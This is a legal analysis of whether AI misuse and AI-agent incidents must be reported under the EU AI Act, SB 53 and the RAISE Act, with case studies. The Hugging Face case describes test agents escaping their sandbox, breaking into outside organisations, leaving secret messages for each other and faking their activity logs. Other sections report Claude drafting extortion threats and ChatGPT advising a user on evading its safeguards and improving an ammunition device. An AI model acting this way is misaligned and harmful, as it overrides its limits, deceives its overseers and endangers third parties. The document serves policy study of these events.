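| Scheduled theft from cloud storage by suspected Russian spies, 2026 | Set up the jobs in advance | Probably |

The extortion operation is hard to classify. Anthropic first wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take and how to word the threats. Three months later, when it compared the operation with the espionage campaign, it described the humans as "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true, because a person can direct an operation and delegate many of its decisions. But a developer's wording in a blog post could later look like an admission about its legal duty.

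The suspected Russian operation shows why the test should apply to particular conduct and not to a whole campaign. A person made each targeting decision, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. Whoever set up the schedule seems to have planned the theft rather than supervised it, since nobody was watching when it happened, though a developer could argue that setting up the schedule counts as supervision.

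Ransomware gangs also mix human and AI work. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's analysis for the security company Bitdefender, describes an attack in which some parts show a human at the keyboard and others an AI agent working in a loop. According to Coker's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026), the attackers stole financial data from a group of British schools in September. If such an attack caused catastrophic losses, it would matter whether the human or the AI had done the damage. The answer is easier where a person routinely approves the model's work, because that approval would normally take the attack outside the state laws. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes such "human-approved AI workflows", which targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

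Developers can't always tell whether a person was present. Anthropic inferred that the model was acting independently partly from the speed of its requests, and partly because it took in far more data than it wrote out for anyone to read. Speed alone is weak evidence, because the intrusion at the internet provider took 13 minutes, long enough for someone to give the kind of approval that took the spies two to ten minutes.

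### Adding up victims and losses

None of the known losses comes close to the $1 billion threshold. If all 17 victims of the extortion operation had paid $500,000 each, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold. Passing it would have taken more than 2,000 such payments. A few of the demands were higher, but not by enough to change the conclusion. The Russian-speaking criminals who later attacked AI companies hoped to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one earlier victim's data. Even at $2.5 million each, they would have needed more than 400 such thefts.

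Large numbers of stolen records do not necessarily mean large property losses either. Copying someone's travel history takes no property from them, so the theft of 50 million passenger records from an airline might not pass the threshold, even though a loss of just over $20 per passenger would be enough. Criminals can, however, use stolen payment cards to take money, though banks may block many of the cards first. The hacktivist's database of political supporters could do great harm to thousands of people without destroying any property, and the state laws have no category for a mass invasion of privacy.

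Espionage could plausibly cause $1 billion in losses through stolen trade secrets. Both state laws include intangible property, and a secret loses much of its value when a competitor gets it, even if the owner still has a copy. The suspected Russian spies stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The design of a major company's unreleased chip might be worth far more. The owner may need months to estimate such a loss and may not want to tell the AI developer about it, so the developer would rarely know that an attack had passed the threshold.

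Under the disputed reading that any harm from a catastrophic risk is enough, the developer would have to estimate the damage the attack could foreseeably have caused, rather than the actual damage. An attack on a software supplier with thousands of customers is the strongest candidate, because an intruder who can copy all their data may also be able to delete it. I know of no public estimate for any of these cases.

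Whichever reading is right, the losses must arise from a "single incident", which neither law defines. The most sensible test seems to be whether the losses have one immediate cause. When ShinyHunters affiliates broke into one supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers, all the losses came from the same break-in, so they should count together. The 17 extortion victims are better seen as 17 incidents, because the criminal broke into each organisation separately and set a separate ransom.

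The espionage campaign falls between these. The hackers used one system to attack several targets at the same time, which supports treating the campaign as a single incident. But Claude kept the targets separate and a person had to approve each break-in, which supports counting several. The case for a single incident is slightly stronger for the 2026 attack on about 30 AI companies, because the attackers found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes. A court might still reasonably count each company as a separate incident, just as it might count 30 burglaries if a burglar used the same key on 30 doors.

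Developers have an interest in counting each attack separately, but a regulator could object that dividing a campaign into small parts should not let it escape the law. The method of counting matters less in the EU, where the Act has no minimum number of victims and no financial threshold, but it could still affect whether an infringement of fundamental rights is large-scale. A hundred small thefts of personal data might each be too minor to report but reportable when counted together.

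### Why closer direction makes a report less likely

The more closely a criminal directs a model, the less likely the attack is to be reportable in California or New York. Suppose two people each use the same model to destroy $2 billion of a company's data. One tells the model to attack and lets it run without supervising it. The other chooses each server and approves each deletion. Only the first attack is a critical safety incident, although the model did the same damage in both and the second attacker was, if anything, more deliberate.

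The difference would be harder to defend if people died. If a gang used a model to shut down several hospitals, directing it step by step, and 60 patients died, the attack would probably still fall outside both state laws because the gang supervised the model. Under the AI Act, one of those deaths would be enough to make it a serious incident if the model had contributed to that death.

Human direction also makes it harder to add the losses together, because each time a person chooses a new victim or approves a new break-in, the developer has another reason to say that a new incident has begun. If a model moves from one victim to the next without human approval, its attacks are more likely to count both as unsupervised and as a single incident.

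This matters because the most autonomous attacks don't seem to be the worst. Anthropic writes that autonomy and harm are "separate axes" and that several of the most serious compromises in its September report came from operations "where a human directed every step". Of the two attacks on software suppliers, AI agents did nearly all the work in the theft that affected about 200 customers. In the one that affected thousands, the hacker seems to have used Claude more as an assistant, to understand the supplier's systems and build tools for copying the data. Only the smaller theft has a reasonable chance of passing the supervision test.

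The legislators may have had a good reason for the condition. Hackers caused enormous losses long before they had AI models, and other laws already punish them and require many victims to report breaches. A model that carries out attacks with nobody in charge is a newer danger, and the developer may be the only one able to explain it. But the same legislators covered human attackers who get expert-level help with a biological weapon, presumably because a model could give them abilities they would otherwise lack. Anthropic's cases suggest the same is true of hacking, since people working alone ran campaigns that would previously have required a team.

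## Case: banned accounts, and a ban followed by killings

None of the three laws makes a ban itself reportable, so the legal question is what harm the person's use of the model led to. For most banned accounts, the developer doesn't know. In the best-known case, OpenAI closed a teenager's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and about eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The model's role in the killings is uncertain.

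### Bans for scams and child abuse material

A scammer can be banned for breaching the terms of service whether or not anyone lost money. The number of bans, even the 11.4 million that Anthropic imposed in six months, therefore doesn't show how many serious incidents occurred.

A developer may see little of a scam that uses its model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia, using both manual prompting and an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers a group in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling schemes and impersonated police. In such cases, the developer sees the scammers' scripts, but the victim usually pays through a bank or cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian group only after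 a lead from WhatsApp, which could see a different part of the operation.

If a partner like WhatsApp tells a developer that victims have lost their savings, the developer may have to report a serious incident in the EU, because the effect of a loss on people's livelihoods is a factor in the Commission's draft guidance. The state laws would still not apply, even to a chatbot that defrauded people without supervision, unless a single incident cost more than $1 billion.

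Fraud that relies on stolen personal data can also qualify in the EU as a breach of data-protection rights. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September report ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, which showed buyers a map of the cardholders' addresses. His platform also let users search several leaked French datasets, including about 400,000 telecom customer records with bank details. A provider whose model helped build such a service might have to report a large-scale breach of those rights even if it didn't know whether any buyer had used a card.

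Developers also publish how often they report child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's 15,079. Anthropic's breakdown suggests that few such reports are likely to be serious incidents. In 12,614 of its reports, software matched an uploaded file with a known image, so the abuse had happened before the user gave the file to Claude. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet in the databases of known material. Only 193 concerned other exploitation, such as grooming, trafficking or imminent danger to a child, and these are the most likely to involve harm that a model contributed to. If a man used a chatbot to write grooming messages to a child and then abused her, the harm to her health could make the case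 a serious incident.

### Sexual images and influence operations

Unlike the state laws, the AI Act's fundamental-rights category can cover abuse that does not physically injure anyone or destroy property. The category applies only if someone has breached a specific obligation in EU law and, on the Commission's reading, done so on a large scale.

Sexualised images of real people fit this category best. Owen and Hayes report in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that in January 2026 people used xAI's chatbot Grok to generate millions of such images of women and children without their consent. A picture of an identifiable person is personal data, and someone who uses a chatbot to undress her in a picture and then posts the result has no lawful basis under the GDPR. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that the exemption does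 not cover publishing on the open internet. The causal link is also unusually simple, because the model made the images.

The reporting duty applies only if some of the victims or users were in a place where EU law protects or binds them, which is very likely with millions of images. It also covers only models with systemic risk. If a chatbot passes image requests to a separate, smaller model, the provider could argue that the duty doesn't cover the smaller model.

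Child sexual abuse images are the worst of these, but they may fit the definition less easily. EU law on child sexual abuse mainly requires member states to criminalise certain conduct, so a user who generates such an image breaks national law but not necessarily an obligation "under Union law". The GDPR covers images of real children but not of invented ones. The AI Act's new ban on systems that generate such images covers much of the rest.

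Influence operations are a much weaker fit. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States, and who asked ChatGPT for code to automate social media logins. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) mentions a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Even if the same people had targeted a German election, it would be hard to say which obligation they had breached, because lying about politics from a fake account breaks a platform's rules but seldom breaks EU law.

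The AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and a covert campaign could breach that requirement. The provider would still have to decide whether the disclosure rule protects a fundamental right and whether the campaign significantly interfered with that right. A campaign whose posts almost nobody read would not meet the draft guidance's test, however many accounts it used.

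Campaigns against particular people are more likely to qualify as serious incidents. In its February report, OpenAI linked a user's descriptions of certain tactics to online activity against dissidents and critics around the world. The GDPR covers organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. If a group used a model to compile files on thousands of exiles in Europe, the provider would have good reason to report it. It is less clear whether the GDPR can bind a foreign police force.

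### The ban and the shooting at Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account over conversations involving gun violence. Staff then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). They closed the account but told nobody outside the company because they did not find "credible and imminent planning". The news site Seek Your Sounds quotes the standard at the time as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

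Some employees apparently disagreed. Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen staff debated whether to alert the authorities. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered its user a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

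On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, in a statement reproduced in Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). But the provincial government says OpenAI did not mention the attacker's account when it met provincial officials the day after the attack, at a meeting arranged earlier, and that it asked for an RCMP contact a day later. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which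 its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave that account to the police too.

### The verdicts at two moments

The table applies the laws as if all three had been in force throughout.

| | Day of the ban, June 2025 | OpenAI links the account to the killings, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not reportable, because nobody had been hurt | Reportable if ChatGPT probably contributed to a death and the Act covers deaths in Canada |
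| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not reportable, because nobody had been hurt | Not reportable, because a person carried out the attack with ordinary guns |

In June 2025, OpenAI had a warning, which none of the laws requires a developer to report. Even the broader bill that New York's legislature passed that month would probably not have covered it, because a school shooting would rarely reach the bill's threshold of 100 casualties. The state laws' duty to report imminent danger within 24 hours would not have applied either without a critical safety incident.

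By February 2026, eight people were dead. The state laws require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so at least 43 survivors would also have had to be seriously injured. Even if she had killed 60 people, the attack would not have qualified, because guns are not on the laws' list of weapons and the model did not act by itself. For the same reasons, the attack would not be reportable under the any-harm reading either.

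In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its own safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. This does not fit the category for models that deceive their developers, because the category requires evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the definition of that risk does not cover help with a school shooting. The advice did arguably help to subvert the developer's controls, which the category also requires.

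The location in Canada makes no difference to either state law, and on a literal reading it makes none to the AI Act.

Given the actual dates, OpenAI's duty to report under the EU AI Act could depend on which model answered each message. OpenAI banned the first account before the duty began on 2 August 2025, so that account can only have used older models, for which OpenAI has until August 2027 to comply. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had no such extra time. If the second account used GPT-5, the duty to report could have applied in February 2026, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

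### Whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths

British Columbia says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Even if that is true, it doesn't make the shooting a serious incident. Article 3(49) concerns an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and the detection system worked when it flagged the account. People then decided not to call the RCMP. If OpenAI had only a warning sign, the deaths resulted from what the shooter did and arguably from what the company failed to do, but not from the use of its model.

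The second account is a better candidate for a malfunction, because OpenAI's system for recognising banned users failed to recognise her. But this failure led to the deaths only if she would have acted differently without ChatGPT, which still depends on what the chatbot gave her.

Some reports suggest that ChatGPT gave her practical help. In November, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. If she used the device at the school and it affected how many people she could shoot, some of the deaths might not have happened without that advice, which would satisfy the but-for test. The advice probably did not contribute to the deaths if she never used the device.

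Encouragement is harder to assess. The judge in the American lawsuits has called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems "a central issue". The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT answered requests for violent sexualised fantasies. A chatbot that repeatedly engages with such fantasies may strengthen someone's intentions, and the AI Act covers indirect causes. But nobody can know what she would have done without the chatbot, and she may have had the same intentions before she used it.

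Signatories to the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, don't have to resolve this before reporting, because a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. If the reports about the device are accurate and she took it to the school, OpenAI would struggle to deny having that suspicion. If the logs contain only her own violent writing and the chatbot's refusals, OpenAI would probably have nothing to report.

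Outsiders will soon be able to judge some of this themselves. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, The Canadian Press reports. She exempted conversations about weapons and explosives, including "tactical advice and operational guidance". That exemption is sensible for public safety, but it also covers the messages most relevant to whether the model contributed.

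### When OpenAI calls the police

None of the three laws required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025, so the decision depended on the company's own policy. OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referral by the time of O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and OpenAI can consider a danger imminent even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of users who return after a ban.

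The formal standard has changed little. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Under almost the same wording in 2025, OpenAI did not call the police in a case it would now report. The outcome depends on how reviewers apply the standard, and the company can change how they apply it without telling anyone. Most bans, including those for violence, remain between OpenAI and the user.

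Canadian politicians want more control over such decisions. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report. In March, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the previous year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

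The courts may impose a duty before any legislature does. McIntyre reports that victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district had filed 41 lawsuits by 19 November. One plaintiff relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

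The reporting duties would stay the same whichever side wins. If the plaintiffs win, developers in California may owe damages when they ignore a credible threat, but they would still have no critical safety incident to report. OpenAI may owe nothing for what ChatGPT wrote if it wins on free speech, but the duty to report under the AI Act doesn't depend on liability.

### The duty to report suspected crimes in Article 18

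The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, does require some companies to contact the authorities before anyone is hurt. Article 18 applies when a hosting provider becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons" has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. The provider must promptly report its suspicion to the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which state that is, it must inform the authorities where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

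Article 18 sets a much lower threshold than the three AI laws, because suspicion of a future crime is enough. The threshold is also arguably lower than the one in OpenAI's policy, since the danger does not have to be imminent. If a user in Bremen had written what the plaintiffs say Van Rootselaar wrote, and trained reviewers had considered the user a credible threat, a hosting provider would have had to tell the German police.

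It is disputed whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT and Claude store users' prompts and uploaded files so that people can return to old conversations, which fits the definition quite well. The answers fit less well, because the model writes them. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted by Tech Policy Press, doubts that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's three categories of service, including hosting.

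On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties from January 2027. The Commission called the chatbot a "hybrid service", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The DSA distinguishes search engines from hosting services, so the designation doesn't by itself bring Article 18 into play. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that much of what people do in the chat interface involves no web search, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself.

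The companies' own reports give some indication of whether their chatbots count as hosting services under the DSA. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, separately from its search function, among the services it covers. It also describes notices from users under Article 16, a mechanism that the DSA requires only of hosting providers. But the same report covers a developer forum and a catalogue of custom chatbots, which are more obviously hosting, so this isn't a clear admission that ChatGPT is a hosting service. Anthropic says that some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the DSA and others outside it.

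Article 18 probably covers a chatbot that keeps users' conversations for them. The article refers to "any information" that gives rise to a suspicion, so it shouldn't matter whether the model or the user wrote the alarming part. But no EU court has decided whether Article 18 covers such chatbots, and a provider could argue that storage is only incidental to a service whose purpose is to generate text.

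Even on this view, Article 18 would almost certainly not have applied to Tumbler Ridge. The DSA covers services offered to people in the EU, and the attacker, the victims and the crime were all in Canada. Article 18 is meant to inform the police about a dangerous person, whereas the AI Act's serious incident reports are meant to inform a regulator about the model. After a killing in Europe, a provider might have to make both reports.

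### The arguments over wider referral

OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement partly because a mistaken referral can lead to a police visit that distresses the person concerned. MobileSyrup reports that Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, has defended the company's decisions by citing the privacy of more than a billion users. He has also denied that public relations played any part in those decisions. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that it did.

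With so many users, even a low error rate would be a serious problem. If one in a million of a billion users were planning an attack, and the company wrongly referred one in 10,000 of the others, the police would receive about 100,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 real ones. Many of the false alarms would concern novelists, frightened teenagers and people who describe violent thoughts because they want help controlling them. Some of those people might stop asking for help if they thought the company might report them to the police. The DSA's preamble reflects a similar concern, stating that the law gives hosting providers no legal basis to profile users to find possible crimes.

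The argument for wider referral is that a company with only chat logs is poorly equipped to decide that a threat isn't serious. The police may know that the person owns guns or that neighbours have complained about the person. A ban also doesn't remove the danger, and it may make things worse because the company can no longer see what the person does next. In this case, the attacker opened another account.

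The Tumbler Ridge case supports a narrower change than reporting every violent conversation. Software had already flagged the account and people had read it, so the false alarms of mass scanning are a weak reason for not referring it to the police. A rule could require referral when trained reviewers consider a threat credible, even if they can't tell whether it is imminent. Reviewers would still make mistakes, and the number would depend on how cautious they were. OpenAI's transparency page doesn't yet help anyone estimate that number, because it gives the 28 emergency requests that governments made to OpenAI in the first half of 2026 but not the number of users OpenAI referred to the police.

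## Case: AI agents that left their tests and hacked outside organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The companies had told the models to hack, but only inside a test environment, and no criminal was involved. The AI system clearly caused the intrusions here, whereas in misuse cases lawyers can dispute whether it caused the harm. The dispute in Europe is whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. California officials have said that the OpenAI breach was not reportable.

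### What the agents did

OpenAI (2026) made the first disclosure on 21 July, and its August technical report added the dates. On 8 July, *agents* (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them offline. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. By 13 July they had taken credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its production systems. They also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services.

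Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the attack to its own test on 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its network, and told Hugging Face that day. OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, staff investigated another alert and advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

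Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the test machines had internet access by mistake, while the instructions told Claude that they had none. Claude therefore took most of the real systems it found for part of the exercise. The incidents involved three models:

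- Opus 4.7 stole credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

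Anthropic identified all three by 24 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies briefed the European Commission before going public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Anthropic's account mentions the victims, its testing partner and the operator of the package registry, but no authority.

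### Whether the breaches were serious incidents

These cases fit the opening words of Article 3(49), "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", much better than misuse does. The Commission's draft guidance gives unexpected behaviour as an example of an incident, and an agent that attacks a real company during a simulation fits that description. The model also carried out the intrusion itself, so nobody has to assess how much it helped a human attacker.

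Harm is the difficult element. Nobody died or was hurt, and neither company describes a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft of personal data could infringe fundamental rights, but several hundred database rows would not meet the draft guidance's large-scale requirement, even if every row described a person. If the Code of Practice is read narrowly, so that a cyberattack must lead to one of the Act's four harms, the published facts don't establish a duty to report any of the breaches.

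On the broad reading, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to count as a serious incident. The attack on Hugging Face was plainly serious, and the intrusion into the security company probably was too. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI's filings do not show a consistent practice. It sent the AI Office a formal incident report about a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a May incident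 involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

If anything, the wiki is the weaker candidate for a mandatory report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a disused website full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories. OpenAI may have filed out of caution, or because the case was already attracting attention. Foo's article does not say whether the July briefings about Hugging Face and the Claude incidents counted as formal reports.

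### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. If the exemption covers the summer's breaches, the Act doesn't require companies to report them, however serious they were.

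Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when it escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements and the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

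*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission said, more broadly, that providers' duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Code uses nearly the same phrase, "entire model lifecycle", and recital 115 applies the reporting duty to a model's "development" as well as its use. A duty that covers development is hard to reconcile with an exemption for everything that happens before release.

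One way to reconcile them is to read the lifecycle language as covering only models that reach the market. A company that sells a model would then need to have managed its risks during training as well, while a prototype that never goes on sale would stay outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market, and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act in the European Parliament, believes the Commission has the powers it needs.

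The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to keep their tests inside the laboratory, so this limit on the exemption does not seem to help the Commission, even though the agents ended up attacking real companies.

The answer may differ between the models. In its first disclosure, OpenAI contrasts GPT-5.6 Sol with a "pre-release" model, which implies that it was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was on the EU market in July, the exemption no longer covered it. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with reduced safeguards that customers could not buy, but reducing a model's safeguards does not obviously make it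 a different model.

The exemption protects OpenAI much better for the research prototype, which caused most of the harm. Constantin (2026) made this point in August in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The official's escape theory has little basis in the text of the exemption, which depends on what the developer has done with the model, not on where its effects are felt. The theory is still sensible policy, because a victim is no better off when the model that hacked it was unreleased. For Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, much depends on whether each was already on sale when its test ran, which Anthropic does not say.

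### What the AI Office has done so far

The breaches happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. When asked about the breaches on 31 July, Commission officials said only that they were in contact with both companies and would see whether to follow up more formally.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also listed external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews reported the same day that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

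Stanciuc reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations, which can end in fines, might open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

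Even if the investigations open, they may not settle what counts as a serious incident. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The duty to assess risk is separate from the duty to report incidents, so the Commission could decide the whole case without ruling on reporting. It would still have to address the research exemption, and that part of its decision would matter for reporting too.

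### The verdict in California and New York

Both state laws expressly cover a developer's own use of its models, so the European argument about testing hardly arises there. The obstacle to treating the case as a reportable incident under these laws is the amount of harm.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. It is not public whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed a report anyway, because such reports are confidential and OpenAI did not name the authorities it had spoken to.

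OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the statutory category for loss of control requires death or bodily injury. Even a minor injury would have been enough, but the breaches injured nobody. If the agents had searched for their answers in a hospital's systems and delayed a patient's treatment, OpenAI might have had to report a critical safety incident, even if the attack had been otherwise identical. The category fits Anthropic's incidents less well, because the company had mistakenly left the path to the internet open and says Claude did not deliberately try to escape.

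The agents' conduct fits the catastrophic risk category, which covers carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision. OpenAI's staff looked into the test on 27 June and let it continue, but nobody approved an attack on Hugging Face or knew one was coming. However, there is no sign of losses anywhere near $1 billion, so the category excludes all the breaches on the high-threshold reading.

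On the disputed reading that any harm from a catastrophic risk is enough, a regulator would have to show that the attack could foreseeably have caused losses on a catastrophic scale. Many companies download software and models from Hugging Face, and the agents briefly modified one of its private code repositories. An attacker who wanted to sabotage those companies might have done enormous damage with that access. These agents were looking for test answers, and their change never reached a released product, so the case for foreseeable catastrophic losses seems weak to me on the published facts. Snow's remark is consistent with both readings, so it does not show which one Cal OES prefers.

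That leaves deception, the only category that requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through its elements for the Hugging Face breach:

- In July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and therefore whether they had deceived OpenAI.
- Any deception arguably fell outside a test designed to elicit it, because the test measured hacking ability and did not invite the models to attack a real company.
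- They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish, because the damage was limited and most improvements in AI models increase the potential consequences of what models do.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations meant to provoke the deception. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad.

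The first element looks stronger now than it did in July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent report in late August, more than two weeks after Snow testified. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. The limited damage also counts less against the third element than Arnold and Llerena suggest, because this category concerns what the deception reveals about future risk. OpenAI itself describes the hacking abilities on display as "a critical shift in the security landscape". The question is therefore closer than the August testimony implied, though a developer could still reply that stealing test answers is a long way from killing 51 people, and Cal OES might well agree.

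Anthropic has a stronger argument on deception, because it found no model pursuing a goal of its own and describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

The answers would have been the same under the RAISE Act if it had been in force. New York's broader bill of June 2025 would have been more likely to cover the OpenAI breach, either as autonomous behaviour that no user had requested or as a failure of technical controls.

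### If a criminal had directed the same intrusion

Suppose a criminal had used an ordinary GPT-5.6 account to break into Hugging Face and take the same data.

| Legal question | A criminal directs the model | The model acts alone in its developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI Act cover the model? | Yes, if it is on the EU market and has systemic risk | Disputed if the model is unreleased |
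| Did the AI system cause the intrusion? | Depends on the uplift it gave | Yes |
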